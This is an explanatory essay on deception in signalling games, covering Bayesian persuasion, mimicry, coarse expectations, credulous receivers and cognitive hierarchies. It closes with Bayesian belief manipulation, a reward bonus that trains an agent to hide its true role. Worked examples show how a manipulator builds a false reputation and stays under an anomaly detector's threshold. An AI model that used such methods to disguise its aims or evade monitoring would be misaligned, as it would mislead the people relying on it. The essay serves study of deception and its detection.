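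Some Bayesians complained to Francetich and Kreps that it was unnatural to calculate an average given the true state, presumably because the person updating does not know it. In a model of deception the calculation is natural, since the sender often does know the state. It also shows how far disguise can lower the receiver's credence. If a Red player wants to minimize the receiver's average credence in Red, and the receiver will learn whatever policy Red adopts, Red's best policy is to copy Green players exactly and take *a* one time in five. The receiver's credence then stays at 1/2, and any other policy would raise its average. All of this assumes that the receiver is right about Red's policy.

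### Persuading a rational judge

Senders often care more about what the receiver does than about the receiver's credence, and in such cases they can gain a good deal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of error, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 1/2. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full result.

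With no investigation, the judge would always acquit. With one that revealed the whole truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in every seven innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Result points to guilt | Result clears the defendant |
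|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the defendants whose result points to guilt are guilty, so the judge's credence in guilt after seeing that result is exactly 1/2 and she is willing to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

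The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquittal to conviction when her credence reaches 0.5. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0 does not hurt him, since she would have acquitted anyway, while raising it to 0.5 wins a conviction. He therefore clears some defendants completely so that the evidence against the others is just strong enough to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of possible posteriors "Bayes plausible" if they average to the prior, and they prove that a sender who is free to design the investigation can produce any such set. This requirement also limits how often the prosecutor can win, because credences that average 0.3 and never fall below 0 cannot reach 0.5 more than 60% of the time. If the judge required a credence of 0.9, he could win at most a third of the cases.

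The judge is better informed than before, but only the prosecutor benefits. The judge still decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, as she would have done by acquitting everyone.

Whether the prosecutor has deceived the judge depends on the definition of deception. When an innocent defendant's result points to guilt, the judge's credence in innocence falls from 0.7 to 0.5. This makes her beliefs less accurate and benefits the prosecutor, who chose the investigation for its effect on her decisions. These cases, 30 out of 100, appear to meet Fallis and Lewis's conditions for deception. By the traditional definition, he never deceives her, because he does not know that the defendant is innocent, he reports everything he finds, and a credence of 0.5 is hardly a belief in guilt. The traditional verdict seems better here, because the judge has all the prosecutor's evidence and knows how he got it.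 He has kept her from learning more, which is closer to withholding information than to deceiving.

The case looks different if the prosecutor knows from the start who is guilty. Suppose he declares every guilty defendant guilty, along with three in seven innocent ones. The judge's credences are the same as before, but now he is lying about 30 people. He would also have no reason to keep to this policy. Once the judge was convicting on his word, he would declare everyone guilty, and when she realised this, she would ignore him and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid the problem by assuming that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known.

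In the game of hidden roles, no law holds players to a policy. The receiver trusts a player if its credence that the player is Red is at most 2/5. If Green players always took *b* and Red players took it two times in three, the receiver's credence after seeing *b* would be exactly 2/5, and it would trust five players in six. But any Red player would then prefer to take *b* every time, and if they all did, the credence would be 1/2 and the receiver would trust no one. No equilibrium of this game includes any trust. If one action earned more trust than the other, every player would take it, so the receiver would learn nothing about their roles from it and would not trust them. If both actions earned the same nonzero trust, the credence after each would have to be 2/5 or less, which is impossible because the credences must average 1/2 across players.

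### Deception in equilibrium

A signal continues to influence receivers if enough of its senders have a reason to be honest. In an example from a reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be to the north, south, east or west. She meets a witness who knows where it is. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help her, and the rest want to send her as far from it as possible. She knows these proportions, and the witnesses know that she does.

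Helpful witnesses tell the truth, hostile witnesses name the opposite direction, and she does best by going where the witness tells her. This is an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. If going towards the object is worth 1 to her, going directly away −1 and going sideways 0, following the advice earns her 1/3 on average, compared with 0 for choosing a direction at random.

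Now suppose that the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south". The receiver's credence in south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, and she walks the wrong way. Her credence in north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, because she can now rule out east and west. Her logarithmic inaccuracy therefore falls from 1.39 to 1.10, so by that rule the witness has not misled her, though by the Brier rule her inaccuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.89. It is hard to deny that the witness deceived her, and the case counts against any test based only on the credence in the truth.

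Sobel points out that, under his definition, deception can occur in particular states even when the receiver's beliefs are a correct response to the sender's strategy. This is because the definition compares the message with what else the sender could have said. If the hostile witness had said "north", the receiver's credence in north would have been 2/3. Sobel's example has two states, 0 and 1, and two messages, A and B. The sender always sends B in state 1, but sometimes sends A and sometimes B in state 0. Sending B in state 0 is deceptive because A would have revealed the truth.

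A receiver who reasons correctly cannot be deceived if each state has its own message, because the receiver then always learns the truth, or if the receiver ignores every message. Between these extremes, deception is common. Sobel notes that it is typical of games of pure conflict, such as poker, in which a privately informed player must randomise and the opponent sees what that player does. Fallis and Lewis also think that a definition should allow that a poker player can deceive an opponent who knows that the player sometimes bluffs.

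A theorist could instead define deception as producing beliefs that do not match the sender's actual strategy. Deception would then be impossible in equilibrium by definition. The drawback is that a poker player who bluffs at the equilibrium frequency would never count as deceiving anyone.

### The firefly that males have learned to expect

The predatory firefly that copies another species' mating signal is harder to classify than the hostile witness. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives a fictional numerical example. A male exploring part of a forest has a credence of 1/3 that a mate is there, 1/6 that a predator is there and 1/2 that there is nothing. When predators first copy the mating signal, he still takes it as proof of a mate, so a predator's signal lowers his credence that a predator is there from 1/6 to 0.

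Males' expectations adjust over many generations. If every mate and every predator flashes, a flash leaves the male with credences of 2/3 in a mate, 1/3 in a predator and 0 in nothing. His credence in a predator has doubled, so if a predator is there, both the logarithmic and the Brier rule score his credences as more accurate than before. The essay asks whether the flash is still deceptive once males' expectations take the predators into account. It compares this question with one from a business executive, who wondered whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows that he and his colleagues lie all the time.

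The male can be better informed and still fly to a predator. Suppose that finding a mate is worth 1 to him, meeting a predator is worth −1, and the flight itself is worth −1/4. Before he sees a flash, the expected value of the trip is 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/4 = −1/12, so he stays. After a flash it is 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, so he goes. Responding to flashes is the right policy for him, even though a third of the flashes he responds to lead him to a predator.

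The same reader who proposed the witness case argues that the accuracy test is applied to the wrong credence. The flash moves the male's credence in a predator in the right direction, but it also raises his credence in a mate, which is why the predator copies it. His estimate of the trip's value rises when it should fall.

Another reader makes a similar point about people. Suppose 2% of people are evil liars, and the rest always tell the truth and are half good and half evil. A stranger says she is good, and the listener's credence that she is good becomes 0.96. If she is in fact an evil liar, the listener's credence that she is one has risen from 0.02 to 0.04, so by the logarithmic rule the listener knows more than before. But the listener wanted to know whether she was good or evil, and the credence that she is evil has fallen from 0.51 to 0.04.

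These examples show that whether a signal counts as misleading depends on how finely the model divides the possibilities. If the model distinguishes only between a mate being present and absent, a predator's flash raises the male firefly's credence that a mate is present from 1/3 to 2/3, which misleads him under every rule. Presumably the model should separate possibilities when the difference matters to the receiver's choice. This settles the case of the evil liar if the listener would treat all evil people alike, but it does not settle the firefly's case, because finding a predator is very different for a male from finding an empty patch of forest.

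By Sobel's definition, whether the flash is deceptive depends on what else the predator could do. If it can only flash or stay dark, the flash is not deceptive, but staying dark would be, because darkness would leave the male certain that nobody was there. The flash is deceptive only if the predator has another signal that would raise the male's credence that a predator is present more than the flash does.

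Fallis and Lewis (2019) consider two ways to avoid their conclusion that the flash is not deceptive at equilibrium. One is to say that a signal can mislead without making credences less accurate. They reject this because they think it would also count a person as misled on learning that the ball is not under the third cup. The other is to say that deception doesn't require misleading the receiver, only preventing the receiver from becoming better informed. They reject this too, because most philosophers would describe such a sender as keeping someone in the dark rather than deceiving them.

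Fallis and Lewis changed their verdict two years later in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, which treats mimicry as a prototype of animal deception that any account should include. They accept that the receiver correctly learns that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. They still hold that a deceived receiver must be misled, but they now use a new account of the signal's propositional content (what it represents as being the case) to explain how the flash misleads him.

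Any such account must explain why the flash means "mate" when it is equally good evidence of "mate or predator". *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* illustrates the problem with a teacher who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. A child could not determine from the frequencies alone whether "dog" means "probably a dog, possibly a tree", or whether it means "dog" and the teacher sometimes lies.

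In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch (2014) defines a signal's content by the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, rather than at the actual frequencies. This equilibrium is the closest stable arrangement in which different states of the world get different signals. For the fireflies, it is presumably one in which only mates flash, so the predator's flash has false content. Artiga and Paternotte reach the same verdict by appealing to the flash's function, which is to put the male in the state that a real mate's flash would cause. They insist that this state must not have the content "sexual partner or predator", since that content would always be true.

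That account fits a real firefly, whose nervous system may well have one response to the flash and no way to represent odds. It fits an ideal Bayesian receiver less well, because such a receiver has no state that simply represents a mate. It has only a credence of 2/3 that the signaler is a mate, which is exactly what the evidence supports. If the flash deceives this receiver, the falsehood must be in the signal, because the receiver has not drawn a false conclusion from it.

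Sobel distinguishes lying from deception. If sellers exaggerate the quality of their goods and buyers discount the claims correctly, the claims are lies but deceive nobody. The same is true of inflated letters of recommendation. In such cases the executive's excuse is a sound reply to the charge of deception, because a buyer who knows how much sellers exaggerate can work out the true quality. A male firefly cannot make this correction, because he knows how many flashes come from predators but not whether a particular flash does. Expecting lies in general therefore protects a receiver only if it can also correct for the particular lie.

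*Maybe Lying Can't Exist* argues that the predatory firefly's flash depends on honest communication but not the reverse, whether or not people call the flash "deceptive". Males respond to it only because females looking for a mate use the same signal. With the payoffs above, males would keep responding until predators sent more than three-eighths of the flashes. Beyond that point, males would ignore the flash, and the females looking for a mate would lose their signal too.

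## What kinds of mistaken expectation let a sender mislead a receiver systematically?

The theorems that protect a receiver who reasons correctly assume that it knows the sender's policy. In the game of hidden roles, the receiver expects Red players to take *b* 40% of the time. Suppose that Red players start taking *b* every time, while Green players still take it 80% of the time and the receiver's expectations stay the same. Whenever the receiver meets a Red player, its credence that the player is Red falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it assumes a policy that Red players no longer follow.

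The receiver's beliefs are now also wrong on average. Players take *b* in 90% of games, so its average credence in Red is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.375, although half of the players are Red. It trusts everyone who takes *b*, and since 5/9 of them are Red, it loses 0.7 per game. It avoids everyone who takes *a*, although all of them are Green. With accurate expectations, it would trust only players who take *a* and gain 0.2 per game. The difference, 0.9, is the receiver's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by responding best to the senders' actual policy.

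A receiver that kept good records would soon notice the change, so a theory of systematic deception has to explain why the mistaken expectation lasts.

### A rogue in the population

One explanation is that the receiver knows how senders behave on average but not how this particular sender behaves. Fallis and Lewis discuss a theory of this kind by Gregory McWhirter (2016), who holds that a sender deceives when it benefits from misusing a signal. Misuse means departing from the way the population uses the signal, and it has two conditions:

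1. The true state is more probable given the signal from this sender than given the same signal from an average sender.
2. Some false state is less probable given the signal from this sender than given the same signal from an average sender.

A receiver who treats the sender as average will therefore give too little credence to the truth and too much to some falsehood. Suppose only one player in the game of hidden roles always takes *b* when it is Red, and it otherwise plays like everyone else. When this player takes *b*, the receiver's credence in Red is 1/3, but it should be 5/9. Both conditions hold, and the player gains the receiver's trust.

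This kind of deception can continue even if the receiver's information about the average is always up to date. If a share *r* of Red players are rogues who always take *b*, Red players take it with probability 0.4 + 0.6*r* overall. The receiver keeps trusting players who take *b* as long as this probability is no more than 0.53, so up to two in every nine Red players can be rogues. Because a rogue wins the receiver's trust every time and an ordinary Red player wins it only 40% of the time, ordinary Red players have a reason to become rogues. Once too many do, the receiver stops trusting players who take *b*.

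Fallis and Lewis argue that misuse is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. It isn't necessary because a whole population can mislead. If all the amphibious females in Game 1 give the misleading call equally often, none of them departs from the population's use.

To show that misuse isn't sufficient, they describe a rogue who is more informative than other senders. Three states are equally likely, and the population's use of a signal moves the receiver's credences from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). The rogue sends this signal in the first two states and never in the third, so the correct credences after hearing it from the rogue are (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the first state is true, both of McWhirter's conditions hold. But the receiver's credence in the truth has risen from 1/3 to 2/5, and its new belief is wrong only in being too cautious.

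The second objection is more damaging because it shows that McWhirter's conditions are met whenever a sender differs from its reputation, even if the difference doesn't harm the receiver. They work better as a description of one cause of deception than as a definition of deception.

### Correct averages applied to the wrong situation

A receiver may also know how each kind of sender behaves on average but not how that behaviour changes with the situation. This is the basis of a theory of deception by two economists, Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*. Their receivers put several situations into one group and expect a sender to behave in each of them as such senders behave across the whole group. This expectation must be accurate as an average. The expected probability of an action is

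the sum of (frequency of each situation × probability of the action in it) / the total frequency of the situations in the group.

Common situations therefore influence the expectation more than rare ones. In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel (2026) defends the assumption that people expect the same behaviour in every situation. Many theories are consistent with what someone knows if they know only the average behaviour, and the simplest is that behaviour doesn't vary.

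*Towards a theory of deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005), an earlier version of the theory, illustrates it with the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact. In its example, some people are manipulative and slightly dislike looking others in the eye, while the rest slightly enjoy it. In most encounters nothing is at stake, so manipulative people look away. In the few encounters where the other person has a decision to make, everyone makes eye contact. A receiver who groups all encounters together will take eye contact as a sign of honesty, because people who make eye contact are more likely to be honest on average across those encounters.

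If μ is the share of people who are not manipulative and λ is the share of encounters in which something is at stake, the receiver's credence that someone who makes eye contact is not manipulative is

μ / (μ + λ(1 − μ)).

Suppose that half of people are manipulative and that something is at stake in one encounter in five. After eye contact, the receiver's credence that the sender is not manipulative is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. The correct credence is 0.5, since eye contact carries no information when something is at stake. If the receiver does what the sender wants only at a credence of 0.8 or more, the deception works as long as something is at stake in no more than a quarter of encounters.

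The mistaken expectation about Red players could arise in the same way. Suppose that in 60% of their games nobody is deciding whether to trust them, and that they always take *a* in those games and *b* in the others. The belief that Red players take *a* 60% of the time is then true, and every new batch of games confirms it. But it is wrong whenever a receiver uses it to decide whether to trust them, because they always take *b* in those games.

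Ettinger and Jehiel connect this mistake to what social psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and neglect the circumstances. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, some participants wrote difficult quiz questions from their own specialist knowledge and others tried to answer them. The answerers concluded that they knew less than the questioners, ignoring the advantage of choosing the questions.

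### Building a false reputation

The same theory explains how a sender can prepare a deception in advance. In Ettinger and Jehiel's simplest formal example, a sender and a receiver play the following game twice. The table gives the sender's payoff, and the receiver loses the same amount:

| Sender's action | Receiver plays L | Receiver plays R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 7 |
| B | 5.5 | 0 |

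If both players are rational, the receiver plays L with probability 4/9 and R with probability 5/9. This limits its average loss to 35/9 per round, or 7.8 over two rounds, whatever the sender does.

Now suppose that half of senders are rational and half are coarse. A coarse sender knows only how often receivers play L and R over the two rounds together. The receiver can't tell which kind of sender it faces. It knows how often each kind plays each action, but it too groups the two rounds together.

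In equilibrium, the coarse sender plays U in both rounds. The rational sender plays U and then D. The receiver therefore has accurate averages: coarse senders always play U, and rational senders play U half the time and D half the time. It reasons as follows:

1. Before the first round, it expects U with probability 3/4 and D with probability 1/4. L has an expected loss of 3.75 and R has an expected loss of 4, so it plays L.
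2. It sees U. Since it believes that a rational sender would play U only half the time, its credence that the sender is coarse rises from 1/2 to 2/3.
3. It now expects U with probability 5/6. L has an expected loss of 4.2 and R has an expected loss of 3.7, so it plays R.

The rational sender then plays D and gets 7, for a total of 12. If it had played B in the first round, it would have got 5.5 instead of 5, but the receiver would have recognised it as rational and played L again, limiting its total to at most 11. The sender therefore gives up half a point in the first round to look coarse and gains at least 1.5 points in the second.

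Step 2 is the mistake. Both kinds of sender play U in the first round, so seeing U should have left the receiver's credence at 1/2. The receiver loses 10 on average over both kinds of sender. It could have limited its loss to 7.8 without knowing anything about senders. If it had known what each kind does in each round, it would have played R and then L and lost 5.5, so its regret is 4.5.

Economists usually explain reputation as a way to make a commitment believable, such as a shop's commitment to fight any new competitor. Commitments don't help in a game of pure conflict, because a rational opponent can always secure its guaranteed payoff. Ettinger and Jehiel's example shows that a reputation can still help a player in such a game if the opponent draws the wrong conclusion from it.

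The published paper applies the theory to the sale of a house. The seller admits to small defects in the heating system, which makes the buyer think the seller is probably honest. The buyer is then more likely to believe the seller's next claim, that somebody else wants the house. Ettinger and Jehiel later tested the tactic of telling the truth until the moment that matters in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021).

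The receiver's beliefs can even be the reverse of the truth. Jehiel describes an employer who watches a new employee during a probation period, then decides whether to monitor the employee closely or leave them alone during a much longer second period. Employees work in the second period only if the employer monitors them. Impatient employees do no work on probation, while those patient enough to plan ahead work for about half of it.

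The employer knows how much each kind of employee works on average but doesn't know that monitoring causes the difference. Impatient employees usually end up monitored, so they appear hard-working, while patient employees usually end up unmonitored, so they appear lazy. When an impatient employee does nothing on probation, the employer becomes almost certain that the employee is patient, and therefore lazy, and imposes monitoring. When a patient employee works for half of the probation period, the employer thinks it likely enough that the employee is impatient, and therefore hard-working, and doesn't impose monitoring. The impatient employee then works and the patient one doesn't, which keeps the averages as they were.

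This could not happen to a receiver who knew each kind of sender's policy, since its average credence in the truth would never fall.

The theory's main weakness is that its predictions depend on how receivers group situations. Jehiel acknowledges that nearly all applications take the grouping as given. He suggests basing it on the information people could plausibly get or on what they would find salient, much as economists must decide what each player in a model knows. But a modeller who can choose the grouping freely can probably explain a wide range of mistakes after the fact. The theory is more convincing when there is independent evidence of how people receive their information, for example when an employer's references are known to describe former staff only in general terms.

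### Receivers who believe what they hear

Credulous receivers make the simpler mistake of taking a message literally, or following some other fixed rule, whatever the sender's motives. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allies' decision to feint at Calais before landing in Normandy on D-Day. If both sides are rational, announcing where an attack will come should have no effect, because the attacker would exploit any defender who believed it. Crawford adds players of limited rationality and finds cases in which rational players exploit them without being fooled themselves.

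A lie helps the attacker only if enough defenders would believe it. Suppose an attacker says "Calais", then attacks either Calais or Normandy, and succeeds if the defender is at the other place. If 70% of possible defenders believe the message, the attacker should go to Normandy and will succeed at least 70% of the time. Rational defenders can predict this and go to Normandy too, but there are too few of them to make Calais the better target. If only 40% believe the message, rational defenders can divide themselves so that half of all defenders are at each place. The attacker then succeeds half the time wherever it goes, as it would have without the message. Ettinger and Jehiel note that Crawford's model has a similar threshold, below which even players of limited rationality do as well as they would among rational players.

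Credulity has a different effect when the two sides' interests partly coincide. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider a financial analyst who knows what a share is worth but wants investors to value it more highly. If talk cost nothing and all investors were rational, they would allow for the analyst's bias. The analyst could then convey only part of the information, and investors would value the share correctly on average.

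Suppose instead that a quarter of investors believe whatever number they hear. The share is worth 50, and the analyst wants investors' average valuation to be 51. In equilibrium the analyst says 54. The sophisticated investors know that the analyst always adds 4, so they value the share at 50. The naive investors value it at 54, and the average is ¼ × 54 + ¾ × 50 = 51. In general, if the analyst wants to raise the average by *b* and a share *c* of investors are naive, the message is

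true value + *b*/*c*.

The analyst has no reason to exaggerate more or less than this, because the average is already where the analyst wants it. The analyst exaggerates more when fewer investors are naive. If only a tenth were naive, the analyst would say 60, and each naive investor would be wrong by 10 instead of 4.

Sophisticated investors do well in this equilibrium because they learn the exact value. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) likewise finds that the possibility of a naive receiver makes the sender's information more precise than if everyone were strategic, but biases the action taken. Kartik and colleagues argue that if all investors were rational, a bank would gain by removing its analysts' conflicts of interest, because the conflicts would only make its advice less informative. With naive investors, the bank can profit from the conflicts,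 so there may be a case for a law that separates research from investment banking. Such a law would protect naive investors and would not affect sophisticated ones.

These results hold only if the scale has no upper limit. For a share worth 53, the formula gives a message of 57, which the analyst could not send if the highest possible value were 55. When there is a maximum, the analyst's messages can reveal the exact value only up to some point below it.

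Exaggeration is also weak evidence that anyone is credulous. Kartik and colleagues find that a sender inflates messages similarly when every receiver is sophisticated but the sender has a reason to avoid lying, such as legal penalties or conscience. The sender then exaggerates until the disadvantage of going further would cancel the benefit, and the receivers work out the truth. An observer who saw only the messages might not be able to tell whether they had deceived anyone.

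### A sender who thinks one level deeper

A receiver who considers the sender's motives may still be unable to imagine a sender who considers the receiver's. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) arranges agents in levels that match the orders of theory of mind, with an extra level, −1, for agents that react to events without modelling others. From level 0 up, each agent assumes that others are one level below itself. A level-0 agent infers what others want from what they do. A level-1 agent assumes that others make such inferences, so it can predict how its own actions will change their beliefs.

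An agent therefore cannot correctly model anyone who reasons at a higher level. Alon and colleagues attribute this to a paradox of self-reference. A higher-level opponent's reasoning includes a model of the agent, so the agent would have to model itself from the outside. In Bayesian terms, the agent assigns the true hypothesis about its opponent a prior probability of 0, which no evidence can raise.

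One of their test games is a repeated ultimatum game. In each round, a sender proposes how to divide some money, and both players get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer. Suppose that a level-0 receiver believes there are two equally common kinds of sender. Fair senders offer half of the money 90% of the time, greedy senders offer half 20% of the time, and both otherwise offer a small amount. A level-1 sender can begin with five offers of half, each of which multiplies the receiver's odds that the sender is fair by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The receiver is then more than 99.9% confident that the sender is fair. The sender now makes only small offers. After three of them, the receiver is still 78% confident that the sender is fair, and only the fourth brings its confidence below 50%. The receiver eventually decides that the sender is greedy, which is also wrong, because a greedy sender would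 not have planned its opening offers.

Although the receiver can't understand such a sender, it can notice that neither of its hypotheses fits the sender's behaviour. Alon and colleagues give agents a detector that compares an opponent's behaviour with what the agent's models predict. When the mismatch is too great, the agent stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy, such as leaving the game. This may lower the agent's immediate reward, but the threat of it reduces what an opponent can gain by manipulation. In tests on the ultimatum game and a zero-sum game, the method led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation by opponents that reason more deeply.

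The example above shows how such a detector could work. In ten rounds, a greedy sender has a 3.3% chance of offering half five or more times, and a fair sender has a 0.2% chance of making five or more small offers. A receiver that raises an alarm whenever both probabilities are below 5% will therefore raise it after five offers of half and five small ones.

A deeper sender who knows this rule can stay within it. A fair sender makes three or more small offers 7% of the time, so a manipulator can make three without setting off the alarm. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper sender can exploit the detector like any other part of the receiver, but argue that it still limits what the sender can do. Raising the threshold to 10% would leave the manipulator only two small offers, but the share of fair senders who set off the alarm by chance would rise from 1.3% to 7%. If the receiver rejected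 all further offers from these fair senders, both sides would lose whatever they could have gained from those offers.

Alon and colleagues suggest that such an oversensitive detector could explain some suspicious and conspiratorial thinking in people. These people would see deception too often without having an elaborate theory of others' plans.

They also write that agents at lower levels are "doomed to be manipulated" by those at higher levels, which is too strong for agents with a safe option. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, a receiver who plays L with probability 4/9 in each round loses at most 7.8 on average, however deeply the sender reasons. The receiver doesn't need a model of the sender, but has to give up trying to predict the sender's actions.

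### What experience would correct

The theories differ in what the receiver already has right and in what it would have to learn to stop being misled:

| Receiver's mistake | What it has right | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a rogue as an average sender | The average policy of all senders | A record of each sender's behaviour |
| Groups different situations together | The average policy of each kind of sender | A separate record for each situation |
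| Takes messages literally | The ordinary meaning of the message | A comparison of past messages with the facts |
| Cannot represent a deeper sender | The policies of shallower senders | A new hypothesis about the sender |

Literal belief should be the easiest mistake to correct. An investor who checked the analyst's forecasts would find each one too high by 4 and could start subtracting 4. Kartik and colleagues assume that naive investors don't do this. That is reasonable if new investors keep arriving, but less reasonable for an investor who has followed the same analyst for years. A rogue's advantage depends on anonymity, so it ends when receivers can recognise individual senders and share information about them.

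Coarse expectations can last much longer, because the receiver's averages are correct and more data of the same kind will only confirm them. Jehiel interprets his equilibria as the points at which learning has settled down among people who each play once, guided by statistics from earlier players. A receiver who played Ettinger and Jehiel's game repeatedly could also learn from its own results. It expects to see D in a quarter of first rounds but never does, and if its expectation were correct, the probability of seeing no D in 20 games would be 0.3%. It would also lose 10 per game on average when it expected to lose about 7. The deception therefore survives more easily when each game has new players than when the same two play repeatedly.

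With a deeper sender, experience can make the receiver's beliefs worse. If the sender in the ultimatum game makes seven offers of half and three small ones in every ten rounds, each set of ten multiplies the odds that the sender is fair by 4.5⁷/8³, or about 73. The receiver grows more certain of something false because it has only two explanations, and fairness fits the offers better than the other. But the detector improves with experience. Three small offers in ten are unremarkable, while a fair sender would make 30 in 100 less than one time in a million. A manipulator who wants to stay hidden for that long has to behave almost exactly like a fair sender.

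## How does the Bayesian belief manipulation model work?

Aitchison and colleagues designed Bayesian belief manipulation (BBM) to train an artificial agent to hide its role in a game. The agent uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually takes the better-rewarded actions more often. BBM adds a bonus to the game's rewards. The bonus is positive when the agent's action is expected to lower the probability another player assigns to the agent's true role, and negative when the action is expected to raise that probability.

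### An earlier model without probabilities

BBM builds on Ostari, a system Eger and Martens created for describing actions that change what players believe (*Practical Specification of Belief Manipulation in Games*, 2017). Ostari represents a player's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, and the player believes whatever is true in all of them. It also records how each action appears to each player, since players may see different parts of the same action.

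Eger and Martens illustrate this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Suppose a player's first card is a red 1. A hint that it is red removes every world in which it has another colour, but she still doesn't know its number. A second hint that it is a 1 removes the worlds in which it has another number, so she now believes it is a red 1. Ostari can also search for a sequence of actions that would give a player a chosen belief. Eger and Martens suggest using this to generate detective stories in which the murderer tries to make the detective suspect someone else.

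Ostari can represent beliefs about beliefs to any depth, but a player in it either considers a world possible or doesn't. This is a serious limitation in hidden-role games, where most actions could come from a player of any role, though some roles take them more often. In Ostari, such an action rules out no worlds, so it leaves everyone's suspicions unchanged. Eger and Martens (2019) later note in *A Study of AI Agent Commitment in One Night Ultimate Werewolf* that players of this hidden-role game have to estimate how probable it is that each statement is true. BBM keeps the idea of choosing actions for their effect on beliefs, but represents those beliefs as credences instead of sets of possible worlds.

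### Deriving the bonus

The receiver starts with a credence P(*z*) in each role *z* that the sender might have, and then sees the sender take action *a*. What the action reveals depends on what the sender knew at the time. Let *h* be what the receiver thinks the sender has seen so far, and let π_*z*(*a* given *h*) be the probability that a player with role *z* would take *a* after seeing *h*. If the sender's true role is *t*, Bayes' rule gives the receiver's new credence in it:

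P(*t* given *a*) = π_*t*(*a* given *h*) × P(*t*) / the sum over all *z* of π_*z*(*a* given *h*) × P(*z*).

Dividing both sides by P(*t*) gives the Bayes factor for the truth. The sender can't calculate this directly, because it observes neither the receiver's credences nor what the receiver thinks it has seen. It therefore uses estimates of both, P′ and *h*′:

ρ = π_*t*(*a* given *h*′) / the sum over all *z* of π_*z*(*a* given *h*′) × P′(*z*).

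The top line is the probability of the action for a player with the sender's true role. The bottom line is the average probability of the action over all roles, weighted by the receiver's estimated credences. The bonus is −ln ρ, and the sender learns from

total reward = game reward + α × (−ln ρ),

where the scale α determines how much the bonus counts against success in the game. After each action, the sender updates P′ by the same rule, so that it can keep track of the receiver's suspicions.

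### A telling action and a disguise

Suppose the sender is red and estimates that the receiver has credences of 0.2 in red, 0.2 in green and 0.6 in blue. It can shoot towards the general, whom red players want to kill, or it can do something that is typical of green players. The table gives the probability of each action for each role and the credences that would follow:

| Role | Credence before | Probability of shooting | Credence after shooting | Probability of green-looking action | Credence after green-looking action |
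|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Green | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Blue | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

The average probability of shooting is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.14. The Bayes factor for red is 0.5/0.14 = 3.57, and the bonus is −ln 3.57 = −1.27. The average probability of the green-looking action is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.2, so the Bayes factor for red is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and the bonus is −ln 0.5 = +0.69.

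The two bonuses differ by 1.97. With α set to 0.5, shooting is the better choice only if the sender expects it to gain at least 0.98 more in the game. A large α could therefore produce an agent that keeps its cover and never attacks.

A penalty can't exceed the negative logarithm of the receiver's current credence in the truth, because the new credence can't be higher than 1. Here the current credence is 0.2, so the limit is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. A positive bonus has no such limit and can become very large when the sender does something that players with its role almost never do. Aitchison and colleagues scale the bonus and also clip it, which stops a few extreme values from dominating what the agent learns.

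Because the bonus is a logarithm, the sum of the bonuses for successive actions depends only on the receiver's first and last credences, as long as none are clipped. If the red player makes the green-looking move and then shoots, it gets +0.69 and then −1.66. If it shoots first, it gets −1.27 and then +0.31. Either way the total is about −0.97 and the receiver's credence in red ends at 0.53. But reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards, so the sender benefits from delaying its exposure.

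### What the receiver doesn't know

Suppose the red player can see the general, but the receiver doesn't know the general is nearby. To this receiver, a shot in that direction looks like any other, so it might expect players of every role to fire one 5% of the time. The probabilities in the formula are then 0.05 for all three roles. Their average is also 0.05, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the bonus is 0. The red player receives no penalty for the shot, even though a red player who sees the general is ten times as likely to fire it as a green or blue player.

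The formula produces this result because it uses *h*′, the sender's estimate of what the receiver thinks the sender has seen, rather than what the sender has actually seen. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) present a successor to BBM that, in some games, uses the sender's own observations in place of *h*′. They consider this simpler approach adequate when everyone has a similar view. With the unseen general, however, it would penalize the sender by 1.27 for a shot that revealed nothing.

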